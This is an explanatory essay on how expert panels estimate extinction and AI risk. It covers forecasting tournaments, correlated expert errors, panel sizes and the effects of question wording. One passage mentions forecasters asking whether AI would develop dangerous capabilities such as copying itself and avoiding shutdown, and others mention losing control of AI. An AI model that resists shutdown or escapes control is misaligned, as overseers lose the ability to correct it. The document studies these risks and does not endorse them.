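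*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes giving the 2023 question, word for word, to several hundred models, which returned valid answers to 96.7% of requests. The 10% in the title is twice the human researchers' median. The high response rate doesn't make the models a better panel, because they learn from text that people have written, and their answers may mostly reflect the views of whoever writes most about the subject.

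### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared specialist knowledge with forecasting skill in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person helped settle disagreements. The experts included specialists in particular hazards and people who study existential risk in general.

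The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They discussed and revised their forecasts in teams of their own kind, either all superforecasters or all experts.
3. They joined mixed teams and tried to persuade one another.
4. Each team read another team's summary of the arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts again.

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 when it is made, so the organisers experimented with bonuses for people who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts.

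They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians for all causes, and readers' comments beneath it quote more from the full report. In the table, "domain experts" on AI or nuclear war are specialists in that hazard.

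| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

Domain experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about the chance of catastrophe than about the chance of extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that domain experts expected about three in ten catastrophes to end in extinction, and superforecasters about one in nine. These ratios are rough, because the two medians may come from different people, but they suggest that the groups disagreed at least as much about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe as about whether one would happen, and expertise on a hazard helps little in judging survival.

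According to the Institute, the groups disagreed most about AI, measured in percentage points, and least about nuclear war. As a ratio, their disagreement about extinction was almost the same for both risks. The percentage-point gap is larger for AI mainly because both groups considered AI the more likely cause of extinction.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence" after four months of argument, even among the most active participants. Some participants later blamed the format. One described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week, and recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads.

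Dropouts may also have played a part. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If those rates apply to all 169 participants, about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters remained, which left fewer experts to persuade anyone. One reader suspected that experts who agree to spend months debating human extinction with strangers may be especially open to strange ideas, and suggested personality tests to check this. This is a guess, but the report itself warns that the experts who signed up may not represent their fields.

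### Specialists and other experts

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone is a specialist in all three, so something more general than knowledge of a particular hazard probably affected the answers. It could be temperament, or a belief that civilisation is fragile, which would be a reasonable basis for raising every estimate.

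Toby Ord, who studies existential risk as a whole and did not make his estimates for the tournament, put the existential risk from 2021 to 2120 at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. The tournament's AI specialists gave a lower median for AI (3%), but its nuclear specialists gave a higher one for nuclear war (0.55%), even though Ord's estimates cover more outcomes than extinction. Ord's estimate for AI is therefore 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, while the ratio is about five to one for both the specialists' medians and the superforecasters'.

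The choice of expert can also reverse a ranking, and so change which risk a funder puts first. The superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen was 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Ord put engineered pandemics at 3.3%, or 33 times his figure for nuclear war. RAND's finding that a pathogen could come closer than nuclear weapons to killing everyone supports Ord's ranking.

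Participants who were best at predicting the others' forecasts gave lower probabilities for every danger. That may reflect good judgement, or it may only mean that people with typical opinions can more easily guess what others think. The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's nearer-term questions, and its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well.

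### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, to find out why the groups disagreed. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. The Institute found the concerned experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many members consider existential risk a priority.

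The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world's annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

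| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The debate explained little of even this small change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received from policymakers and the public since GPT-4's release.

The Institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them shows how far apart informed people can be, but not how many hold each view. If a team had treated all 22 as one panel, and the two groups' answers did not overlap, the median would have been halfway between the estimates of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group. With one more sceptic, the median would have been the most worried sceptic's estimate.

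Lack of effort or understanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Participants each put in between 25 and 100 hours, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. The smaller study also gave participants more contact than the 2022 study did, but their views changed hardly any more, which makes complaints about the 2022 format a less convincing explanation for its lack of agreement.

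Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 1.2 points.

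The sceptics also expected powerful AI. Their median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. The groups disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

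Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, for a set of severe outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The wider range of outcomes explains some of the agreement, but so does the longer period. With a cut-off date of 2100, people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can appear to disagree about whether it exists.

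The Institute also found differences in outlook that went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. They distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The concerned participants gave those arguments more weight, and they started from the precedent that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Expertise in AI gives no special authority to judge which starting point is better.

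### A small community with shared assumptions

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised a broader objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021), arguing that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. Its supporters believe that advanced technology could bring an enormous and flourishing future, and they give great moral weight to the risk of losing it. Cremer and Kemp wrote that most people do not share these values, yet the values influence how researchers define risks, classify them and choose remedies. They wanted to separate the study of extinction from this ethical outlook and to make decisions about how to respond to the risks more democratic.

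The objection matters for expert elicitation because agreement within a small community can look like stronger evidence than it is. If ten experts learned the same argument from the same book, their ten estimates provide little more evidence than one. The problem is worse if the experts also nominate one another. Recruiting by publications would not entirely avoid it, because a small group of authors wrote much of the literature that Jehn and colleagues analysed.

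The tournament provides some support for Cremer and Kemp. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the experts gave higher estimates. But people who were already worried about extinction could have attended to meet others with the same concern. A better test would compare specialists in the same hazard who had and had not attended, because their knowledge of it should be similar.

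Other results count against a strong version of the objection. Most of the superforecasters had never been to a meetup, yet their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, far above the upper limit for natural causes that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues inferred from the survival record of the genus *Homo*. People tend to overstate very small probabilities, which might explain some of the gap. But several sceptics in the 2023 study considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". People outside the community may think its estimates are too high and still agree that the danger is serious.

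The usual reply to Cremer and Kemp, that outsiders may lack knowledge of the hazard, is a strong argument on technical questions. A good general forecaster cannot work out in an afternoon whether a virus could be both extremely contagious and almost always fatal, and a panel chosen to represent the public would do worse. Lack of knowledge explains much less of the disagreement over AI. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could restate the other side's case, yet their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

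The reply is also weak where an estimate depends on values, as estimates of existential catastrophe partly do, because virologists and AI researchers know no more about values than anyone else. Cremer and Kemp's objection is weaker for estimates of extinction, which depend less on values. But people who share a background may still overlook the same scenarios or find the same long argument convincing.

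A team can reduce the problem by recruiting from inside and outside the community and publishing each group's answers separately, as the tournament's organisers did. A single median for all 169 participants would have depended partly on how many people from each group accepted the invitation.

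## How many experts a study needs for each topic

The right panel size depends on what the researchers want from the experts. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes two uses of experts. In most studies, experts estimate a quantity, such as how easily bacteria spread in a chicken-processing plant. In a few, they identify what existing assessments have overlooked, as in one study of genetically modified crops.

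A study of extinction needs probability estimates and, for each scenario that might matter, a panelist who knows about it. A panel large enough to estimate probabilities can be far too small to include anyone who knows about an obscure scenario.

### Why a hundred experts can be worth three

When experts make unrelated mistakes, some guess too high and others too low, so averaging their estimates cancels much of the error. Averaging does not remove a mistake they all share, such as one they learned from the same textbook.

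Statisticians describe how far errors are shared by their correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose that n experts are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. The variance of their average answer (the typical squared size of its error) is then

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

where σ² is the variance of one expert's answer. For independent experts ρ is 0, and the variance is simply σ² ÷ n. The number of independent experts who would do as well as the actual panel is therefore

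effective panel size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Experts on the panel | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

A panel's effective size cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however many experts a team recruits. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains this limit by splitting the panel's error into two parts. Adding experts reduces the part that comes from individual mistakes but does not change the part that comes from correlation.

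The last column uses a value from real panels. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels in which 698 experts answered questions from their own fields with known answers. Cooke recorded where each true value fell within the range an expert had given, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. This is not quite the same as ρ in the formula, but it suggests that real panels often provide only as much information as two or three independent experts. The correlation may well be higher for extinction, where experts share a small literature and never find out who was right.

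Cooke also found that the error of a panel's average did not fall as panels got larger, and advises anyone who wants better forecasts to "look for better experts not bigger crowds". The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the panels answered different questions and a few enormous errors dominated the results, including an average that was wrong by a factor of about 100 million. Larger panels also did somewhat better on another measure, how close the experts' stated ranges came to containing the true value as often as they were meant to.

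Ignoring correlation makes a result look more precise than it is. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, notes that most mathematical methods for combining judgements assume independence. If a hundred experts are independent, the typical error of their average is a tenth of a single expert's. If their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.3, it is more than half of a single expert's, so a margin of error that assumed independence would be about five and a half times too narrow.

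Recruiting experts from different backgrounds can help more than recruiting more experts. Suppose a team picks five virologists and five specialists in food supply, and experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between groups. Each group is equivalent to about 2.3 independent experts, so the panel is equivalent to about 4.5. This panel is more informative than a panel of 100 virologists, provided that the food specialists can judge the question as accurately as the virologists.

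### Finding the person who knows

The arithmetic is different when a team wants to find a scenario. If a share q of experts knows about it, and the team picks k experts at random, the chance that at least one of them knows is

chance of coverage = 1 − (1 − q)^k

| Share of experts who know the scenario | 3 experts | 10 experts | 30 experts | 100 experts | Panel needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
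| 50% | 88% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 14 |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 299 |

Going from ten experts to a hundred barely improves an estimate when the correlation between experts' errors is ρ = 0.3, but it raises the chance of including someone who knows a scenario that only 5% of experts know from 40% to 99%. A panel of five to ten may be enough for asteroid impacts, since anyone who studies them knows the main ways they could kill people. The same panel could easily miss a new biological hazard. If one biologist in twenty had thought about mirror bacteria before the public warning of December 2024, a panel of ten biologists that met the month before would have had a 60% chance of including none of them.

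The formula assumes that experts' knowledge is independent, which is often too optimistic. If a team consults two experts from each of five laboratories, and colleagues know the same scenarios, the ten experts cover no more than five independent experts would. The team's chance of covering a scenario that 5% of experts know then falls from 40% to 23%.

A team that already knows of a scenario can do much better than the formula by seeking out a specialist and inviting them directly. Random coverage matters most for dangers the team has not thought of, because even careful recruitment for the scenarios already on its list will not reveal them.

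If only one panelist knows a topic, that person still has to mention the scenario, and the others have to take it seriously. Even then, one person's answer may barely change the median.

### Published guidance on panel size

Most published advice recommends small panels. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that simulations and experiments support using 5 to 12 experts for a fairly robust average. With fewer than five, one unusual answer can change the result, and beyond 12, each extra expert adds very little. The practical advice is to use 4 to 10, because larger groups are hard to manage in discussion, and to recruit a few spares in case some drop out.

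One explanation for the upper limit is that experts' errors are correlated. At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, a panel of 12 has an effective size of 2.8, which is 84% of the effective size of an unlimited panel. Doubling the panel to 24 raises the effective size only to 3.0.

Other sources give similar numbers. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* cites three recommendations: at least four experts, three to five, and six to twelve. Its own study aimed for eight. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) found that studies for clinical trials explained why they chose their number of experts briefly or not at all.

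Delphi panels tend to be larger because participants answer questionnaires, so nobody has to manage a meeting. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* reports panels of four to several thousand people and recommends 8 to 23. It notes that each member of a ten-person panel supplies 10% of the answers.

The figure of 23 comes from *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* (Akins, Tolson and Cole, 2005), which surveyed 23 specialists in healthcare quality and simulated larger panels by repeatedly drawing from their answers. This method can show whether the answers are stable, but not what a differently trained expert would have said. The 23 had similar training, so the result is a poor guide for a subject that draws on virology, farming and military strategy.

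*Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* (Manyara, Purvis and colleagues, 2024) used much more data, from three health surveys with 175, 333 and 553 usable participants. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples at each of many sizes and counted how often a sample gave the same median as the full survey. On average, samples of 20 matched 68% of the medians, samples of 40 matched 76%, and samples of 60 matched 81%. Doubling the sample from 80 to 160 added only three percentage points. They suggest 60 to 80 participants for a survey of several professions, or perhaps 20 to 30 for each group.

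These results measure agreement with a larger panel, which may be wrong. If the 553 people share a mistake, a sample of 60 will reproduce it. The participants also rated items on nine- or ten-point scales, whereas estimates of extinction risk can differ by factors of thousands, so a stable median may require more people.

None of this guidance ensures that a panel includes someone who knows each scenario. A panel of 12, the top of the range in Hanea and colleagues' review, has only a 46% chance of including someone who knows a scenario that 5% of experts know. Manyara and colleagues note that a larger panel has more people who might suggest new items, but they base their recommended numbers on the stability of the ratings.

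Researchers can also easily apply the guidance to the total number of experts instead of the number who understand each hazard. A study with 12 experts and six hazards might have only two people who understand each hazard, which is below every minimum above. *Protocol for a Delphi consensus exercise to identify a core set* cites a more useful rule for a broad study, a minimum of 10 to 18 people for each area of expertise.

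### 272 experts and 24 risks

The 2026 Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, but experts gave detailed ratings only for those they said they knew about, an average of between eight and nine each.

| Risk | Experts who claimed relevant knowledge |
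|---|---|
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 125 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 |
| Environmental harm | 34 |

The organisers required at least ten ratings for each risk, and every risk had far more. The difference between 34 people and 163 probably matters little for the accuracy of the averages. If the correlation between experts was 0.39, as in Cooke's panels, either group's average was about as accurate as one from 2.5 independent experts. The difference matters more for coverage, because if 2% of experts know a scenario, there is a 50% chance that someone in the group of 34 knows it and a 96% chance that someone in the group of 163 does.

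The headline finding was that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual"). A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. A million deaths is about one in 8,200 people worldwide, and financial losses alone could qualify, so the finding doesn't show how likely extinction is.

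The count of 18 is also uncertain. The organisers describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the definition of catastrophe could move some risks across it. False information averaged 12.8%, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a similar panel might have put it below 10%. The organisers calculated these intervals by resampling the experts' answers, which accounts for chance differences in who took part but not for errors shared by the whole field.

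The study's broad categories were its main weakness for finding obscure scenarios. "Weapons and cyberattacks" included both national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. An expert who knew of one unusual route to mass death could only include it in a single estimate for the whole category. However, experts could explain their ratings in writing, and the others read those comments before the next round, so someone with rare knowledge could share it.

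The organisers accepted broad categories because finer ones would have overburdened the experts. For each risk, an expert already had to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, repeat this for a world with sensible precautions, and provide up to 28 ratings of who was vulnerable and who was responsible.

### Nine experts and one kind of attack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues prioritized detail over a large number of experts. They built nine models of how criminals or states might use AI in cyberattacks, and measured the harm in dollars. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. This was a convenience sample, made up of people the team could get rather than a representative selection.

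The nine experts worked on only one model, which was a model of a ransomware attack on a small company. It had ten factors, including the number of attackers, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage per attack. The experts estimated each factor five times, each time assuming that AI could complete a different one of five increasingly difficult test tasks. That made 50 sets of estimates per expert. Each set contained a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two limits, and written reasons.

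The experts did this twice, with a discussion in between, and Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months. Hanea and colleagues cite 20 questions a day as a reasonable load. At that rate, 50 sets would take two and a half days per round.

The detail showed that the experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and that the spread in quantities grew as the tasks got harder. The detail also exposed what looks like a mistake by one expert, who gave a value three times lower than the starting figure for a world without useful AI and seems to have overlooked that figure.

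Suitable experts were too scarce for the other eight models. At the same acceptance rate, recruiting a new panel of nine for each would have taken about 344 more invitations. Murray and colleagues instead used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware model, which had estimates from both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower.

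Simulated experts are easy to add, but they may add little independent judgement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges and found that their errors correlated at about 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Five characters played by one model probably have even more in common. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' answers varied less than the human experts' did, and suggest that the characters may have been too similar.

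The two studies' panels look much more alike when used for estimating than for finding scenarios. The comparison below assumes the correlation from Cooke's panels and treats each study's experts as a random sample, though neither group was chosen randomly.

| | 2026 Delphi study | Cybersecurity study |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts per topic | 34 to 163 | 9 |
| What counted as a topic | A broad category of AI risk | One kind of ransomware attack |
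| Effective panel size | About 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Chance that someone knows a 5% scenario | 83% or more | 37% |

Low coverage did little harm to the cybersecurity panel's task, because Murray and colleagues had already chosen the attack. It was a greater risk when they chose which attacks to study. The team based its nine scenarios on existing classifications and advice from four experts, and favoured attacks that had been common in the past. Four randomly chosen experts would have only a 19% chance of including someone who knows a scenario that only 5% of experts know. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method.

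### Spending a fixed amount of expert time

Few teams can have both a large panel and detailed answers. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) found that more than half of the articles it reviewed combined forecasts from fewer than ten people, probably because collecting expert judgements takes much time and effort. Projects with many forecasters, such as the Good Judgment Project, which enrolled about 2,000 people, asked simpler questions on online platforms.

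A team that can pay for 400 hours of expert time could ask ten people to spend 40 hours each, or 200 people to spend two. At ρ = 0.3, the larger panel has an effective size of 3.3 instead of 2.7, which reduces the typical error of the average by about 9%. That gain disappears if spending less time makes each expert's errors just 10% larger. For a question as complicated as whether anyone could survive a particular pandemic, spending two hours instead of 40 could easily increase errors by more than that.

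For finding scenarios, asking 200 experts is clearly better than asking ten. An expert can describe a neglected danger in two hours. If 5% of experts know of a scenario, a group of 200 would almost certainly include at least one of them, while a group of ten would have a 40% chance.

A team could divide its budget between two stages, first asking a few hundred people from varied fields which dangers others have missed, then giving each serious suggestion to a small panel to study in detail. Each panel should include whoever made the suggestion, because otherwise it may have nobody who understands the scenario. For very new dangers, only two or three people in the world may know enough to give an estimate. An average of so few answers could change greatly if one person dropped out, so readers would learn more from each answer and the reasons for it.

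## How the questions are put to the experts

An awkwardly worded question biases every panel member's answer in the same direction, so recruiting more people does not average out the error. The error can be very large when probabilities are tiny, because most people can sense the difference between 20% and 40%, but few can sense the difference between one in ten thousand and one in ten million.

### Percentages or odds

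Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave their answers as percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

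| Outcome by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median in odds, after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

When the graduates answered in percentages, they seemed almost as worried as the tournament's experts, whose median estimate for extinction was 6%. But they rated extinction as less likely than a particular baby growing up to be president when they answered in odds.

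The follow-up switched from percentages to odds and also added examples, so we can't tell which change mattered. People tend to see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections, so the format alone may suggest a range of sensible answers. But the examples may have had more influence, since both medians are just below the probability of the rarest example. A cleaner experiment would give some people the odds format without examples and others the examples with percentages.

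Neither set of answers clearly reflects what the graduates believed. If the risk stayed constant at 1 in 15 million for every 78 years, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, which is hard to believe. The 5% may be too high because many people seldom write down a percentage below 1.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, doubts that the experiment undermines their answers. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave 10% or 50%, which would be odd answers if they meant a tiny chance. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject have probably come across other rare events while doing so, and their figures are similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest.

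The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks, because the graduates' median was also 5% when they answered in percentages, and still 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The last is stronger, although people may have thought more about AI because they already feared it. Grace also knows of only one experiment that has found so large an effect, and it tested lay people, whereas specialists often have settled views before anyone asks. But even if the effect were a thousand times weaker for the tournament's experts, their 6% would fall to about 1 in 12,500.

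Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes the Institute's plans to find a better way of asking about very small probabilities, which people usually treat as zero but overestimate once asked to think about them. One idea is to name a familiar risk, such as lightning, and ask only whether extinction is more or less likely. A reader of the post suggested asking for the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, for example) and then narrowing it down.

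The same reader proposed showing people what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% for all biological risks and 0.8% for natural pandemics has implied that natural pandemics account for four-fifths of the biological risk, and may want to reconsider. This would catch inconsistent answers, but an expert's answers can be consistent and still be wrong.

Experts seem to need comparisons to judge probabilities this small, but any list of comparisons may pull their answers towards the probabilities on it. A team could test for this by splitting its panel and giving each half a different list, as it could with short and long lists of scenarios.

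### Four wordings in the survey of AI researchers

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report a survey of 2,778 researchers that AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. They expected wording to affect the answers, so they wrote four questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. Almost everyone received the first question in the table and one of the other three, chosen at random.

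| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as human extinction, assuming that machines can one day do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
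| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% on the first question to 51.4% on another. The higher figure must be for the question about control, because only that question had a median of 10%. Depending on the question cited, a journalist could accurately report either that most of the AI researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome or that most of them gave it a lower chance.

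The answers about control are inconsistent with the others. Extinction from losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Yet researchers gave it a higher mean probability, and chance is an unlikely explanation with groups of this size. The same thing happened in 2022. Naming a specific mechanism may have made the danger easier to imagine, a form of the unpacking effect. Alternatively, some researchers may have read the question as conditional and estimated the chance of extinction if people could not control AI.

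The first question produced the lowest mean, although two of its features should have raised it. Respondents had to assume that very capable machines will exist, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. But they also had to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, so any probability they put on disaster left less for the other outcomes. The other three questions required only a single number, with nothing to balance it against.

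None of the four separates extinction from other outcomes. Grace concedes in the FAQ that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction, and that the share may be low, since some wrote about other outcomes in their comments. A headline that shortens the question to "risk of extinction" may therefore overstate how likely respondents thought extinction was.

These are opinions from 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

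### Deadlines and conditions

A constant risk of 0.05% a year adds up to about 5% over a century and 39% over a thousand years. An expert who believed in that risk could truthfully give any of the three figures, and readers would probably react to them very differently.

Adding a time limit to the question made little difference to the AI researchers' answers. Their median estimate was 5% with or without the words "within the next 100 years", and the means differed by less than two percentage points, which could be chance. The researchers may have thought that any such disaster would come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

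Asking for a date instead of a probability had a larger effect. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was by certain years, and the other half how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 17 years.

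The combined forecast for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116 when a similar question asked about machines doing every occupation instead of every task. If an extinction scenario depends on such machines, this difference in wording could determine whether the scenario falls mostly before or after a cut-off date of 2100. The word "occupation" may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers surveyed answered that question after estimating dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and were not told to assume that science continues undisrupted.

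Conditional questions can produce misleading figures when the expert or the reader overlooks the condition. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance that some technology will exist by 2100, and a 25% chance that it would then cause extinction. The unconditional probability that it causes extinction is 5%, but a careless report could give 25%. The question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* included a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI progress that the 2023 survey did not have. This could have led some of the audience to estimate the risk assuming that nobody restrains AI, which might explain part of the audience's much higher median.

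An expert's answer can be more useful when the question states a clear condition. Morris recommends asking how likely a disaster is under each of several policies, so that governments can compare them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes its estimates conditional on evidence that people can observe before any harm occurs, such as a model's benchmark score. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to find the conditions most worth asking about. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions, linked in diagrams that show how the answer to one would affect the probability of another.

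Conditional questions also let experts avoid tiny numbers. A chance of one in a million is hard to judge, but it may be the product of six steps that each have a chance of one in ten. However, errors multiply too, so an expert who doubled the probability of every step would overstate the result by a factor of 64.

Beard and colleagues point out that combining a panel's answers to such questions can also give a different result from asking directly. In this invented example, three experts judge whether superintelligence will arrive and whether it would then cause extinction.

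| | Superintelligence arrives | Extinction, if it arrives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Expert B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert C | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Median | 50% | 20% | 0.9% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 10%, which is eleven times the median of the experts' own overall estimates. If the team had published 10%, the figure would have been far from all three experts' estimates.

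Some studies have experts predict what other people will think, and these results are even easier to misreport. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about three scenarios for AI progress and first published one result as a plain probability. A comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records the correction. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say, by 2030, that events most closely matched the "rapid" scenario. The 23% is a forecast of the panel's opinions, not the probability that experts gave to rapid progress.

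### Specialists who say it cannot happen

Some experts reject the question. In an unpublished study that Beard and colleagues describe, David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about "a natural infectious disease that kills 1 billion people". That is about one person in eight, a global catastrophe but far short of extinction. The specialists had little experience of thinking in probabilities, and they disputed that such a disease could ever occur.

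Manheim explained to the specialists that other natural events could be catastrophic and challenged them to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not be. He then asked what properties a disease would need to kill so many people. After that, the specialists gave useful judgements and agreed reasonably well. Only one still called the outcome impossible, arguing that public health responses would always be enough to prevent it.

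On a favourable reading, Manheim got the specialists to consider an event they had been refusing to consider. Specialists who refuse to consider an event have not estimated its probability, so recording their refusals as 0% would treat a reflex as an estimate. The 1918 influenza killed about 3% of humanity, so a disease four times as deadly is hard to dismiss as impossible. The specialists also feared for their reputations and would not let Manheim quote them, which suggests that professional caution had shaped their first answers.

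The interviewer may also have steered the experts toward his own view. He had made it plain which answer he considered unreasonable, and then had them imagine in detail the disease they doubted. Imagining an event in detail often makes it seem more likely. If he steered all the experts the same way, their later agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

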